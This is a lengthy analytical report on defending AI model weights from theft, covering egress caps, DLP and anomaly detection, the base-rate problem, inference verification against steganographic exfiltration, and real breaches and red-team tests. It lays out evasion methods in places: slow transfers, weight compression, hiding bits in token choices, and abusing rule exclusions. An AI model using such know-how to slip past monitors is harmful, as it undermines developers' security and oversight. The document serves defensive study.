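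Of the problems that Opus had solved and Haiku had failed, Haiku then solved 23–72% on the easier tests and 7–38% on the harder ones. The 72% comes from only twelve problems, and Haiku solved 67% of those when it answered its own questions without Opus's help. On programming problems, it solved 38% with Opus's help and 36% without. Much of the improvement therefore came from Haiku checking its own work. Opus also had the correct answers when it replied, which it wouldn't have for a real customer. A service built this way would usually give customers answers close to Haiku's, and few would pay Opus prices for them.

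A thief can also shorten the copying by compressing the weights. If a 1-terabyte file at 4 bits per parameter were compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter and the model still worked, copying it would take about 3 days instead of 11. The developer would therefore have to base its cap on outbound traffic on the smallest file that a thief could still use.

### Anthropic's limits

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" with its Claude Opus 4 model. These limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights, and Anthropic's systems can block unusual traffic that suggests the weights are leaving. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. It said that setting the limits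 had already improved detection, because staff had to find out what data was leaving its internal systems and why.

Anthropic aims to make copying the weights take longer than detecting the theft, but doesn't promise to make copying impossible. Outsiders can't tell how close it is to that goal, because it publishes neither its cap on outbound traffic nor its detection time. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote only that the controls make large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable". It also said its protections were not meant to withstand state programmes that specifically target the company.

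That had not changed by August. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the next edition, lists limits on outbound traffic first among ten controls for the weights. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so the traffic limits may have gaps that the public version doesn't mention. The company wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet keep out state attackers who use novel chains of unknown flaws.

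A tighter cap is easier to impose on a network with few connections to the outside. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes didn't include matching physical security.

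### A physical cap in the SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025, is drafting a standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines, each within one building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The developer is also supposed to monitor the traffic, with the hardware limit as a backstop in case monitoring fails or an intruder evades it.

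The enclaves sit inside a larger network that has no external connections and that developers would use for training, research and internal work. This removes most of the difficulty with customers, because under the draft the enclaves don't serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to automating AI research, whose best model earns more by doing research than by answering customers. A company that depends on selling access to its best model would have to give up that income or keep a second, less protected copy of the model.

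Even internal use needs some outgoing traffic. The draft suggests ways to reduce it, such as discarding the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, combining results, and moving machines that need a lot of data into the enclave. The strongest model could also write only the plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside the enclave could run it. This approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the output the developer needs. If they aren't, the draft calls for other controls.

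Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a cap, leaving it to depend on the size of the model and the expected attacker. To make copying a 1-terabyte file take a year, a developer would have to limit total outbound traffic to about 2.7 gigabytes a day, or 250 kilobits per second. That is enough for roughly 1.4 billion uncompressed tokens a day, which is a lot for a team to read but could be restrictive for thousands of AI agents. If the thief could compress the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter, as above, copying them would take about three and a half months.

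A cap this low also blocks the developer's own large transfers. Under the draft, staff would have to carry anything above the limit between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training one model across several sites, which requires frequent exchanges of very large files, may become infeasible. They thank the heads of security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic, among others, but this doesn't commit either company to the standard.

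### Ways around a cap

Limiting outbound traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Greenblatt proposed a building with thick walls and one entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves and staff work in groups of five who watch one another. He thought forcing a thief to steal the weights physically would still be a big win. The SL5 draft allows weights to leave the building on encrypted drives, so the safety of those weights depends on the keys and on the people carrying the drives.

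A cap also protects only the copy of the weights behind it. A developer may have other copies at a training site, at several cloud companies and in backups, and a thief will prefer the place with the loosest limit. According to rud.is, Anthropic is concerned that its exposure grows as it adds computing capacity at providers with uneven security. Even with a well-placed cap, the developer has to count every channel that can carry information out. Greenblatt noted that an intruder could vary the timing of messages to send extra bits, though he expected the developer to be able to keep this leakage negligible.

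A cap on outbound traffic does little to delay the theft of small secrets. At 2.7 gigabytes a day, a thief could copy out a 5-gigabyte archive of source code in two days. They could copy out a 32-byte encryption key at once, which may be all they still need if they already have an encrypted copy of the weights from somewhere else. Some companies run a public model with a private adapter, a small file of 10 to 200 megabytes that specialises the model for their work. At a cap of 0.7 gigabytes a day, which might suit a team of about 20 people, a thief could copy out the adapter in 20 minutes to 7 hours, depending on its size.

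A competitor can also collect a model's answers through ordinary accounts and train another model on them. According to rud.is, Anthropic considers about 10,000 transcripts enough for a successful attack if training on them brings a real improvement. At 10,000 tokens each, the transcripts total 200 megabytes, and they leave as ordinary responses to users, which the cap is meant to allow.

An intruder who controls the servers may not need to send out much data. Greenblatt considered an attacker who runs the model on the developer's own servers, without the developer's monitoring, and sends out only the results. He judged this considerably less harmful than losing the weights, since the access ends when the developer discovers it, but it could still cause great damage. A few pages describing an unknown flaw in widely used software would fit under any traffic cap that lets customers receive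 answers.

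## How monitoring for data theft works and where it fails

A cap on outbound traffic only delays theft, so someone still has to detect it before it is complete. Companies have three main tools for detecting theft. Data loss prevention (DLP) inspects the content of outgoing data, network anomaly detection looks for unusual connections, and access alerts report who opens the protected files.

### Data loss prevention

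Data loss prevention (DLP) software compares outgoing data with descriptions of what must not leave. The simplest description is a pattern, such as sixteen digits that could be a payment card number. For files without such a pattern, the software stores fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the content. A developer could divide a 1-terabyte weight file into a million 1-megabyte pieces and store a 32-byte fingerprint of each, which would take only 32 megabytes. A single match would be strong evidence of theft, because ordinary traffic should not contain a megabyte of a model's weights.

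Encryption defeats both methods because it changes every byte, so no pattern or fingerprint matches. The lossy compression that Brown and colleagues tested would have the same effect, even if the thief used it only to save time. Many companies route traffic through a gateway that decrypts and inspects it, but the gateway can't read a file that the intruder encrypted before sending.

A company can still block any outgoing data that its data loss prevention (DLP) software can't read. This would be unworkable in an office, where staff routinely send encrypted archives, but servers that store model weights have few legitimate reasons to send out unreadable data. Elsewhere, DLP works best against carelessness, such as an engineer uploading a model to a personal storage account. It works less well against state intruders, who are the least likely to send the file in readable form.

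### Network anomaly detection

Network anomaly detection mostly works from connection records, which list the two machines, the time, the duration and the number of bytes sent in each direction. Encryption doesn't hide these details. The software learns the usual values and raises an alert when volume, destination or timing departs from them. If a server that normally sends 50 gigabytes a day to twenty known addresses sends 400 gigabytes to a new one at night, all three are unusual.

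These records don't show what a transfer is for. A new backup contract and a theft can both appear as a terabyte going to an unfamiliar address. The software also records only the connections that pass its sensors, which companies often place at the border of the network, so copying between internal servers may go unrecorded. If an intruder was already active while the software was learning what traffic is normal, the software learned to treat the intruder's traffic as normal too. A developer can't rule that out, given Mandiant's median dwell time of 122 days for espionage.

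### Alerts on access to the weights

The system that stores the weights can log which account, machine and program made each read of the file, and raise an alert for any reader who isn't on an approved list. This alert can come before any data leaves. In the invented example with the 48-hour copy, that gave the developer four days to respond instead of two.

Some thefts involve no unusual read of the weights file. A server that answers customers loads the whole file each time it starts, and an intruder who controls that server can copy the weights from its memory. An intruder using an approved engineer's account also looks like an authorized reader. The logs may not cover backups, or copying by the system that hosts a virtual machine, which is how the BRICKSTORM intruders obtained password stores.

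### Rare thefts and frequent alarms

Even a tiny false alarm rate can produce too many alarms to investigate. Suppose a developer's network makes 10 million outbound connections a day and the monitoring software wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless ones, or about 1,000 a day. If a real theft happens once in five years and the software always flags it, analysts receive about 1.8 million false alarms for every true one. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all takes 167 hours a day, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

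Axelsson (1999) first did this calculation in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a site with a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if detection software caught every intrusion, it could flag no more than 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and he expected staff to stop responding to them. Thefts of model weights are thousands of times rarer than the intrusions in his example.

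Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but makes the software miss more thefts. In an invented example, the software scores each connection for strangeness, and the scores of harmless connections follow a bell curve. A fast theft uses one connection, which scores on average 4.5 standard deviations above the harmless average. A slow theft uses one connection a day for 100 days, and each scores on average only 1 standard deviation above the harmless average.

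| False alarms per day | Chance of an alert on the fast theft | Chance of at least one alert on the slow theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78% | 28% |
| 100 | 59% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 24% | 0.1% |

A team that can handle only ten alarms a day would miss the fast theft more often than not and almost always miss the slow one. At 1,000 alarms a day, the slow theft has a 28% chance of setting off an alarm, but analysts would have to find it among 100,000 false ones. Real traffic also contains more extreme values than a bell curve does, so real thresholds have to be even higher.

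Brown and colleagues assume a fixed daily chance of detection, *p*, so a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1%, a 188-day theft succeeds 15% of the time. But a thief who sends less each day lowers *p*. In the table's first row, the chance of an alert on any one connection falls from 78% for the fast theft to 0.3% for the slow one. Going slowly can therefore make a theft more likely to succeed, even though it gives the defender more days to detect it.

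Adding up traffic over longer periods helps detect slow thefts. If a server sends an average of 50 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 5, a thief who adds 5 gigabytes a day hardly stands out on any one day. Over 25 days the thief adds 125 gigabytes, while the standard deviation of the total is only 25 gigabytes if the daily variations are independent. The excess is then five standard deviations, but the thief has already taken an eighth of a 1-terabyte file. This method works only if ordinary traffic is stable. Google's token traffic doubled in two months in 2025, and an extra 10% would be hard to detect amid such growth.

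Monitoring rarer events also reduces the number of false alarms. If 2,000 servers each load the weights once a day, a false alarm rate of 0.01% gives one false alarm every five days. That is a good reason to put more effort into access alerts than into watching every connection, even though access alerts miss some thefts.

### What analysts do about the noise

Measurements from a working security centre show a similar imbalance. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research facility with a nine-person security team. Network monitoring alone produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About half of the alerts correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate explanation, and at least 27% came from failed attacks. Only 0.01% came from successful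 attacks.

Even 0.01% overstates how common successful attacks were, because one attack can set off many alerts. An intruder in November 2021 set off about 1,100, nearly all through repeated login attempts. The facility had 11 successful attacks in just over four years, or one for every 10.5 million alerts. Network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11. The facility gives outside researchers unusually open access, so a company with a closed network would probably have less noise.

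Analysts who get too many alerts narrow the rules that trigger them. If a nightly backup keeps triggering an alert on large transfers, someone adds an exclusion for the backup server. This is sensible, but an intruder who later takes over that server can transfer large amounts of data without triggering the alert. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) traced such exclusions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An exclusion had an 87% chance of still being in force three years after it was added.

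Exclusions lasted just as long when a rule was the collection's only protection against an attack technique as when other rules also covered it, so nobody seems to have reviewed the most important exclusions first. A program with no special privileges could meet 64% of the exclusions that depended on a file's name or location. Companies adapt public rules to their own networks and may review them more carefully, but they have the same incentives. Adding an exclusion stops unwanted alerts immediately, while removing one requires somebody to find out why it was there.

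*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) tested design principles for network rules at a security centre and found that better rules can reduce the workload without losing coverage. Rules caused much more work if they failed to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, or if they matched a general characteristic of malicious behaviour, which rule writers use to try to catch new variants. A developer that has never seen a theft of weights would need some of these general rules.

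### Machine learning and its test data

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson set out the classic case against relying on machine learning to detect network intrusions in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples, such as spam, but an intrusion detector is supposed to find attacks that nobody has recorded. Errors are also more serious than in a task like recommending books, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be disastrous. Ordinary traffic varies so much, even within one network, that a stable definition of normal is hard to learn. When a detector does flag unusual traffic, an analyst still has to work out whether it is harmful.

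Their last objection was that researchers lacked realistic data for testing. They still recommended using machine learning for narrow tasks where the designers understand both the threat and what the detector has learned.

Researchers have developed several generations of detection algorithms but still lack good data for testing them. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a review, finds that most of the widely used test datasets have flaws that undermine the results. One newer dataset, MAWIFlow, contains real traffic from 2011 to 2021, but privacy restrictions prevent its makers from fully labelling which traffic was malicious. Researchers often have to choose between artificial traffic with known attacks and real traffic in which they can't be sure what was an attack.

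Detectors can score well on artificial traffic by learning accidental patterns in it. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which detectors reached high accuracy on a popular dataset from the destination port alone, a number that identifies the service a connection is for, because the attacks in the data happened to use particular ports. The paper concludes from earlier work that detectors commonly fail when researchers train them on one dataset and test them on another. According to *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), researchers still run such tests too rarely. A high score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform on a live network, where traffic also changes from month to month.

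*Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) tested a detector for data theft over I2P, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. The detector first picked out I2P traffic from all other traffic, finding 99.7% of it with a false alarm rate of 0.006%. It then classified the I2P traffic as theft or web browsing, catching 93% of the thefts but also flagging 12.6% of the browsing sessions.

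About two-thirds of the I2P traffic in the second test was theft, so 94% of the alarms were correct. If only one I2P session in 1,000 were theft, only about one alarm in 136 would be correct. The first step is more useful to an AI developer. Nobody has a good reason to connect a weight store to an anonymity network, so the developer could treat any such traffic as an emergency without knowing its content. But at a false alarm rate of 0.006%, 10 million connections a day would produce 600 false alarms, so the developer should apply the detector only to the machines that hold weights. The paper gives 5–10% as the typical false alarm rate of general anomaly detection, so the 0.01% used in the earlier calculation seems optimistic.

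The best result on live data comes from combining alerts. Roelofs (2024) tested software that merges many weak signals at a company with more than 50,000 employees, and it identified all 592 attacks with two false alarms. This shows that the base-rate problem can be reduced. If two signals each have a false alarm rate of 0.01% and are independent, both go off together for one harmless connection in 100 million, or once every ten days on the imagined network. In practice, the signals may not be independent, because a new backup job may change volume, destination and timing all at once. Combining alerts also can't reveal an attack that set off none, as may have happened with some of the four that network alerts missed at the supercomputing centre. A company that has never had weights stolen is also in a much worse position than the one in the study, because it has no past thefts of weights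 to learn from.

### Servers that only run a model

A server that runs a language model receives requests and sends back answers in a known format, whereas an office network carries video calls, software updates and file transfers. The developer can therefore define what may leave the server and block everything else. This removes much of the difficulty with varied traffic that Sommer and Paxson describe. A thief who can't send the weights openly has to disguise them as answers.

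In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024), Adam Karvonen proposed using a small language model to measure how predictable a model's outgoing answers are. Weights written out as text would look like gibberish, which is less predictable than normal writing. The check can run after the answers have been sent, so customers don't have to wait for it.

False alarms matter less here because nobody has to investigate each one, and the developer only has to keep the total amount of flagged text small. Karvonen calculated that at 100 megabytes of flagged text a day, a thief would need 20,000 days to send 2 terabytes that way. On a service that sends out 1 terabyte a day, 100 megabytes is 0.01% of the traffic. If the filter flagged 1%, the theft would take 200 days.

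But a thief can hide data in natural-sounding sentences, for instance through the choice between two equally suitable words. The small model does not flag either word as unusual. To detect the hidden data, the developer needs to know which word the large model would have produced.

### Recomputing a sample of the answers

Roy Rinberg, Karvonen and three colleagues worked out how to do that in the November 2025 paper *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration*, also titled *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then uses a random number to pick one. Computers generate these numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who has the seed, the model and the preceding text can repeat the choice.

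The repetition matches more than 98% of tokens, but not all of them. Processors round their results, and the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits, so when two tokens are nearly tied, the repetition may pick the other one. The thief can hide data only in this small remaining uncertainty, or by choosing tokens that an uncompromised server would hardly ever produce.

The system works in four steps:

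1. A trusted machine between the model's server and the customers records every request, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server takes a random sample of these records and runs each request and answer through a trusted copy of the model. It processes the whole text in one pass, which is much cheaper than writing it again.
3. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest server with that seed would have been to produce it, allowing for rounding. If the likelihood is above a threshold, the token counts as safe. Below the threshold, it counts as suspicious if it was among the model's eight most probable tokens and as dangerous otherwise.
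4. The security team investigates users or machines with too many suspicious or dangerous tokens.

The companion paper, *DiFR* (2025), treats the check as a statistical test of whether any difference comes from harmless numerical noise or from a departure from the agreed way of running the model. The test can therefore also reveal software faults or a server running the wrong weights, which gives a developer a reason to install it even if no theft ever occurs.

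Rinberg's team could also calculate the most that a thief could hide by any method. If the check accepts only one token at some position, the thief has no choice and can hide nothing there. Two acceptable tokens allow one bit. A suspicious token has eight possibilities, so it can carry at most three bits. A dangerous token could be anything in the vocabulary, so it can carry at most about 16. Adding these up gives the limit for a whole text.

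With the check in place, each token from Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, could carry at most about 0.08 bits of stolen data, less than 0.5% of what it could carry without the check. On a service that sends out 1 terabyte of text a day, a thief could use less than 5 gigabytes of it, so the minimum time to copy a 1-terabyte file rises from one day to more than 200 days.

The gain is smaller against a thief who already hides data in natural text. In the text-only theft that Brown and colleagues describe, each token carries about 3.6 hidden bits, if ten pages are roughly 6,700 tokens. Reducing that to 0.08 would make the theft about 45 times slower, so stealing the compressed model would take about 23 years instead of 188 days. This assumes the result for Qwen3-30B also holds for a far larger model.

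Rinberg's team consider their limit pessimistic because it assumes that the thief's outside partner already knows the model's exact probabilities, which normally requires having the model. They think a thief might come close by first stealing a smaller model or training an imitation of the large one.

### False alarms in the verification system

The paper gives three false-positive rates, which measure different things. The rate in its abstract, below 0.01%, is the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly calls dangerous. The main results also allow the check to call up to another 0.5% of tokens suspicious. These two rates go with the 200-fold slowdown. The third rate, 0.1%, comes from an example in an appendix that uses a different threshold, at which a thief could hide up to one bit per token.

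These rates are all per token. At 0.01% per token, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one dangerous token, far too many to investigate individually. The 0.01% estimate also rests on few cases, at most about 25 tokens per model, because the tests used 500 prompts and no more than 250,000 tokens for each model.

The system avoids much of the base-rate problem by looking at totals. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100 of them. On a service that sends 1 terabyte a day in messages of 2 kilobytes, a sample of that size is one message in 40,000. It would contain about 6 million tokens, of which roughly 600 would be classed as dangerous even if all the traffic were honest. If the errors are independent, that total would normally vary by only about 25, so a rise to 1,000 would be unmistakable. Rinberg's team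 let the developer choose which totals to track, because a thief might concentrate the data in one account or spread it thinly over thousands.

### What the verification depends on

The check can work even if the thief completely controls the model's server, but several other parts must be trustworthy. The record of requests, answers and seeds must be complete and impossible to alter, or the thief can send one answer and log another. The thief must not be able to predict which answers the verification server will sample. The seeds must come from a source the thief can't influence, or the thief could try seeds until an answer the model really generated happened to carry the stolen data, and the check would find nothing wrong.

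The verification server must also be uncompromised. It can be slow and nearly isolated, so it is easier to protect than the servers that customers use. If isolation is too expensive, the paper suggests checking against a version of the code from before the intruder got in. But that requires knowing when the intruder got in, and the logs that would show this may have expired.

The tests covered open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. The results were slightly worse with requests of up to 12,000 tokens, and programming agents often handle far more. The tests didn't include speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Output from commercial services may also vary more than in a laboratory, which would force the check to accept more tokens and leave more room for hidden data. When the researchers sent OpenAI's GPT-4o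 mini one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers diverged at about 5% of positions, compared with 0.2% for a small Llama model on their own equipment.

The method covers only text answers, so a thief could still use images, audio or the other ways around a traffic cap. It can stop an answer from leaving only if the developer holds answers back until they pass, which requires the verification server to check every answer instead of a small sample. A developer that checks samples afterwards can restrict the accounts involved or disconnect the server, but must do so before the thief has the whole file.

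## What monitoring has caught in real intrusions and tests

Investigations of real thefts, and tests in which hired or government hackers attack a consenting organisation, give more direct evidence about monitoring than calculations from assumed error rates. They show whether anyone noticed the attack and, if not, often why.

### Who notices an intrusion

Victims found the intruder themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in the remaining 14%. A year earlier, victims and outsiders each accounted for 43%. Kutscher thinks the change suggests that organisations now see more of what happens on their own networks.

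These figures don't separate espionage from crime. In the ransomware cases, victims made 41% of the discoveries and outsiders 15%. If ransomware made up 13% of the investigations, as CSO Online reported, then victims found about 54% of the other intrusions and outsiders 37%. But most of the other intrusions were also criminal. If 10 of every 100 investigations concerned espionage and outsiders found nine of those, they would need to have found only 25 of the other 90 to produce the same overall split.

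A company can also discover an intrusion without catching data on its way out. Mandiant counts the first evidence of any malicious activity, so a company that finds a backdoor on day 9 is counted as discovering the intrusion itself, even if its files left on day 3. Victims' own monitoring of outgoing data therefore raised the first alarm in at most 52% of Mandiant's cases, and possibly far fewer.

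### Target: alerts two days before the transfer

In late 2013 criminals stole the details of about 40 million payment cards and contact information for up to 70 million customers from the American retailer Target. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the theft from press reports and outside experts' analyses. It was published before Target had finished its own investigation, so some details may be wrong.

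The thieves entered Target's network on 12 November with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Around 28 November, Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on one of its servers. On 30 November the thieves installed a program to carry data out of the network, and a second security product, made by FireEye, raised an urgent alert. It raised more alerts when they updated the program around midnight on 2 December, and data began leaving the network that day.

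So the first alerts came at least two days before the transfer. In the formula for stopping a theft, *a* was earlier than *s*, but the defence failed because *R* never started. Target's security staff did not react to the alerts, and they had not allowed the FireEye software to delete malware automatically. Target's officials testified that they learned of the theft on 12 December, when the Justice Department contacted them. Three days later the company had removed most of the malware.

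The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee thought staff might have taken it for a false alarm if the system often produced them. Acting on the alert would have saved Target hundreds of millions of dollars, but it looked like any other, which is an example of the base-rate problem.

The transfer was poorly hidden. Over two weeks, the thieves sent 11 gigabytes of unencrypted data to a server in Russia by FTP, an old and common way of moving files. They sent it only between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide it among the traffic of busy shopping hours. Target's finance chief told Congress that the company had data loss prevention (DLP) tools. Readable card numbers are among the easiest things for DLP to recognise, yet the committee's timeline contains no DLP alert. Perhaps the software did not inspect that route out of the network.

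The committee suggested a simpler safeguard, which was to let Target's machines upload files only to servers on an approved list. This would have stopped the transfer without software having to recognise a card number. It would suit a server that stores model weights even better, because such a server has few outside connections.

### Equifax: an expired certificate

In 2017, intruders took personal records of about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax over 76 days. The US Justice Department later charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft, which makes this case closer to the threat that AI developers face.

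Equifax had a device that could decrypt and inspect traffic to and from the web portal the intruders used, but the company had let the device's digital certificate expire, so encrypted traffic passed through uninspected. Congress's auditors wrote that the certificate had expired about 10 months before the breach, while a House committee said the device had been inactive for 19 months. On 29 July, staff installed a new certificate and noticed suspicious traffic the same day. They blocked it and took the portal offline the next day.

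The Equifax intruders went unnoticed for 76 days without traffic inspection and were caught within a day once it worked. Because the intruders and the network were the same throughout, this is about as close to an experiment as a real theft gets, and it is the best evidence here that inspecting outgoing traffic can expose a state group. However, Equifax could read this traffic because the intruders used the portal's own encrypted connections, for which the company had the keys. It could not have read files that the intruders had encrypted themselves.

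### Thefts measured in terabytes

Neither theft is much evidence of whether a company would notice a terabyte of data leaving its network. Two other thefts may have been large enough to be better evidence, but the figures for their size come from the attackers.

North Korean hackers were inside Sony Pictures for about two months in 2014. The company learned of it on 24 November, when the hackers wiped its computers and put a threat on employees' screens. They claimed to have taken 100 terabytes but published only a small fraction. At Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims, criminals got in on 12 February 2024 through a remote-access portal that required only a password. They copied data out between 17 and 20 February and revealed themselves on 21 February by encrypting the company's systems. The company confirmed on 7 March that a substantial quantity of data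 had left its systems. The criminals claimed to have taken 6 terabytes.

The table compares the average pace of the four thefts. For Equifax, which has no published volume, it assumes 200 bytes for each person.

| Victim | Data taken | Period | Time for 1 TB at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 11 GB | two weeks | 3.5 years |
| Equifax | 29 GB (assumed) | 76 days | 7 years |
| Sony Pictures | 100 TB (hackers' claim) | about two months | 14 hours |
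| Change Healthcare | 6 TB (criminals' claim) | four days | 16 hours |

At the pace of the Target theft, a 1-terabyte model would be obsolete long before a thief finished copying it. Monitoring that misses a transfer that slow might still notice a theft of weights that had to finish within a month. The Sony and Change Healthcare figures, if accurate, suggest it might not, because they would mean that large companies missed transfers of several terabytes or more. Criminals have a reason to exaggerate how much they hold, to put more pressure on the victim. But even if the Change Healthcare claim were six times too high, the thieves would have taken as much data as one large model file in four days.

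### Thefts caught during the transfer

In a few cases, defenders noticed while data was leaving. Equifax did, but only on the 76th day of the breach. CrowdStrike noticed the 2025 theft from an American law firm before the transfer was complete.

A third case is RSA, a security company whose devices generated login codes for banks and defence contractors. In March 2011, its staff noticed state hackers who were still stealing the secret values behind those codes. An analyst traced stolen files to a rented server the hackers were using as a relay and tried to delete them, but the hackers had already moved them elsewhere. The secret values were a small amount of data, so RSA had almost no time to respond while the hackers copied them.

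Each of these victims lost some data. For an AI developer, though, limiting the loss to part of the weight file might have been a complete success, because a thief needs nearly all of it. The transfer from the law firm lasted about 82 minutes. At 100 megabits per second, the intruders could have sent about 61 gigabytes in that time, or 6% of a 1-terabyte file.

We can't estimate how often monitoring stops a theft from three imperfect cases, because successes are much less likely to become public than failures. Data breach laws generally require a company to inform people whose data was stolen, and listed companies must tell investors about serious incidents. A transfer that the firewall cuts off in its first minute usually triggers neither duty. The company also has a reason to keep quiet, since explaining how it noticed the attempt would help the next thief. Security firms do publish some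 successes, as CrowdStrike did with the law firm, but they choose the ones that make their products look good.

### Government tests at four organisations

Tests with a known attacker avoid much of this bias because the attackers know exactly what they did and can compare it with what the defenders noticed. CISA runs such tests with its own red team, though it chooses which results to publish. It first published results in 2023 and has done so only occasionally since, according to *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt* (Starks, 2026).

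In the test most relevant to espionage, CISA's team imitated a state group at a large US federal agency in 2023 without warning the agency's security staff. The team got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had not fixed, and separately by tricking an employee with an email. It then took control of the agency's Windows network using administrator passwords that a former employee had left in an open file. After reaching its main goals, the team imitated less skilled attackers to attract attention. Five months after the start, the agency's security centre still did not appear to be investigating, so the team told it about the test.

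During this test, a bug in one of the team's programs produced 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in an afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual. If the afternoon lasted four hours, that is about 4.4 megabits per second. A thief who kept up that rate day and night would copy a 1-terabyte file in about three weeks. The comparison with weight theft is loose because CISA does not give the direction of the traffic. The traffic also seems to have involved an ordinary workstation, where a large download would look less unusual than the same amount of data leaving a server that stores model weights.

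The agency's EDR software quarantined several of the red team's tools, including the program from the original email, but staff did not always review those alerts as part of their daily work. System administrators noticed odd network behaviour and looked into it for weeks without telling the security centre. The red team could see them searching, so it moved its software and changed the server that the software contacted. Nobody was monitoring one type of outgoing traffic because the agency thought its parent organisation was doing so.

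The agency had also let most of its machines, including the servers that control its accounts, connect to large parts of Amazon's cloud. This made the team's connections hard to distinguish from normal ones. Afterwards, the agency introduced processes to detect and prevent unexpected connections from its servers to the internet.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a three-month test at a critical infrastructure organisation in which defenders did better. They detected much of the test team's activity on their Linux servers, but only after CISA had officially reported the flaw the team had used to get in. They declared an incident a week later, and over several weeks they reduced the team's foothold to four machines. Without CISA's report, they might have detected the activity much later or not at all.

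The defenders made one of their detections by comparing activity with a normal baseline, which showed somebody using an administrator's key to log in to many machines at unusual times and for unusual lengths of time. This shows that anomaly detection can catch a skilled team that uses valid credentials. But the detection came about a week after the team had sent its contacts proof that it controlled several sensitive systems. The team had also copied out a directory of the organisation's users, computers and permissions, and the organisation wasn't set up to detect the unusual queries this took. CISA concluded that the organisation relied too much on EDR and too little on protections in the network itself.

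In August 2026 CISA published the results of two tests it had run at the same time with similar methods. In one, a government organisation never noticed the test team, which read the security staff's email to see whether it had been detected. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that the staff were receiving thousands of false alarms, many of them ranked as more serious than the real ones. They examined some real alerts, but couldn't work out who owned the system involved and closed them as false. The organisation had several security centres with different EDR products, and none could see what the others saw.

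At the other organisation, a water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link. Security staff isolated the employees' computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. All three times are shorter than the 29 minutes that criminal groups took on average to reach a second machine in 2025.

That success ended the first part of the test, so CISA asked the utility to give the team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed. The team then took full control of the utility's accounts and gained access to every employee's mailbox. The staff detected the team again on a machine next to the industrial control network, where the team's program couldn't run because the machine had no outbound internet access. The staff also received an alert about an abnormal number of requests to Microsoft's interface for cloud data, but only after the team had established cloud access. The utility was good at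 spotting an attack on employees' computers but considerably worse once the attacker was deeper inside its network.

### Simulated data theft

Some companies run simulated attacks on their own live systems. Picus Security, which sells software for this, publishes combined results from its customers. Those customers blocked 7% of simulated data thefts in the first half of 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Picus report finds gaps in post-compromise defence*), compared with 3% in 2025 and about 9% in 2024 (Picus Security, 2025). They blocked 69% of all simulated attacks in 2026, so they were unusually weak at preventing data theft.

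These figures come from a vendor, Picus, that benefits when companies worry about gaps in their defences, but the contents of the test matter more. Picus Security's *Data Loss Prevention (DLP) Testing* describes sending out sample personal data, payment card data and source code in common formats such as PDF files and spreadsheets. DLP should recognise this kind of data most easily. The 7% block rate therefore probably reflects companies that have not set up DLP for that data or that route, or that let it report transfers without stopping them. It doesn't measure how well a carefully configured system would do against a thief who disguised the data, or whether DLP would stop a terabyte from leaving a weight store.

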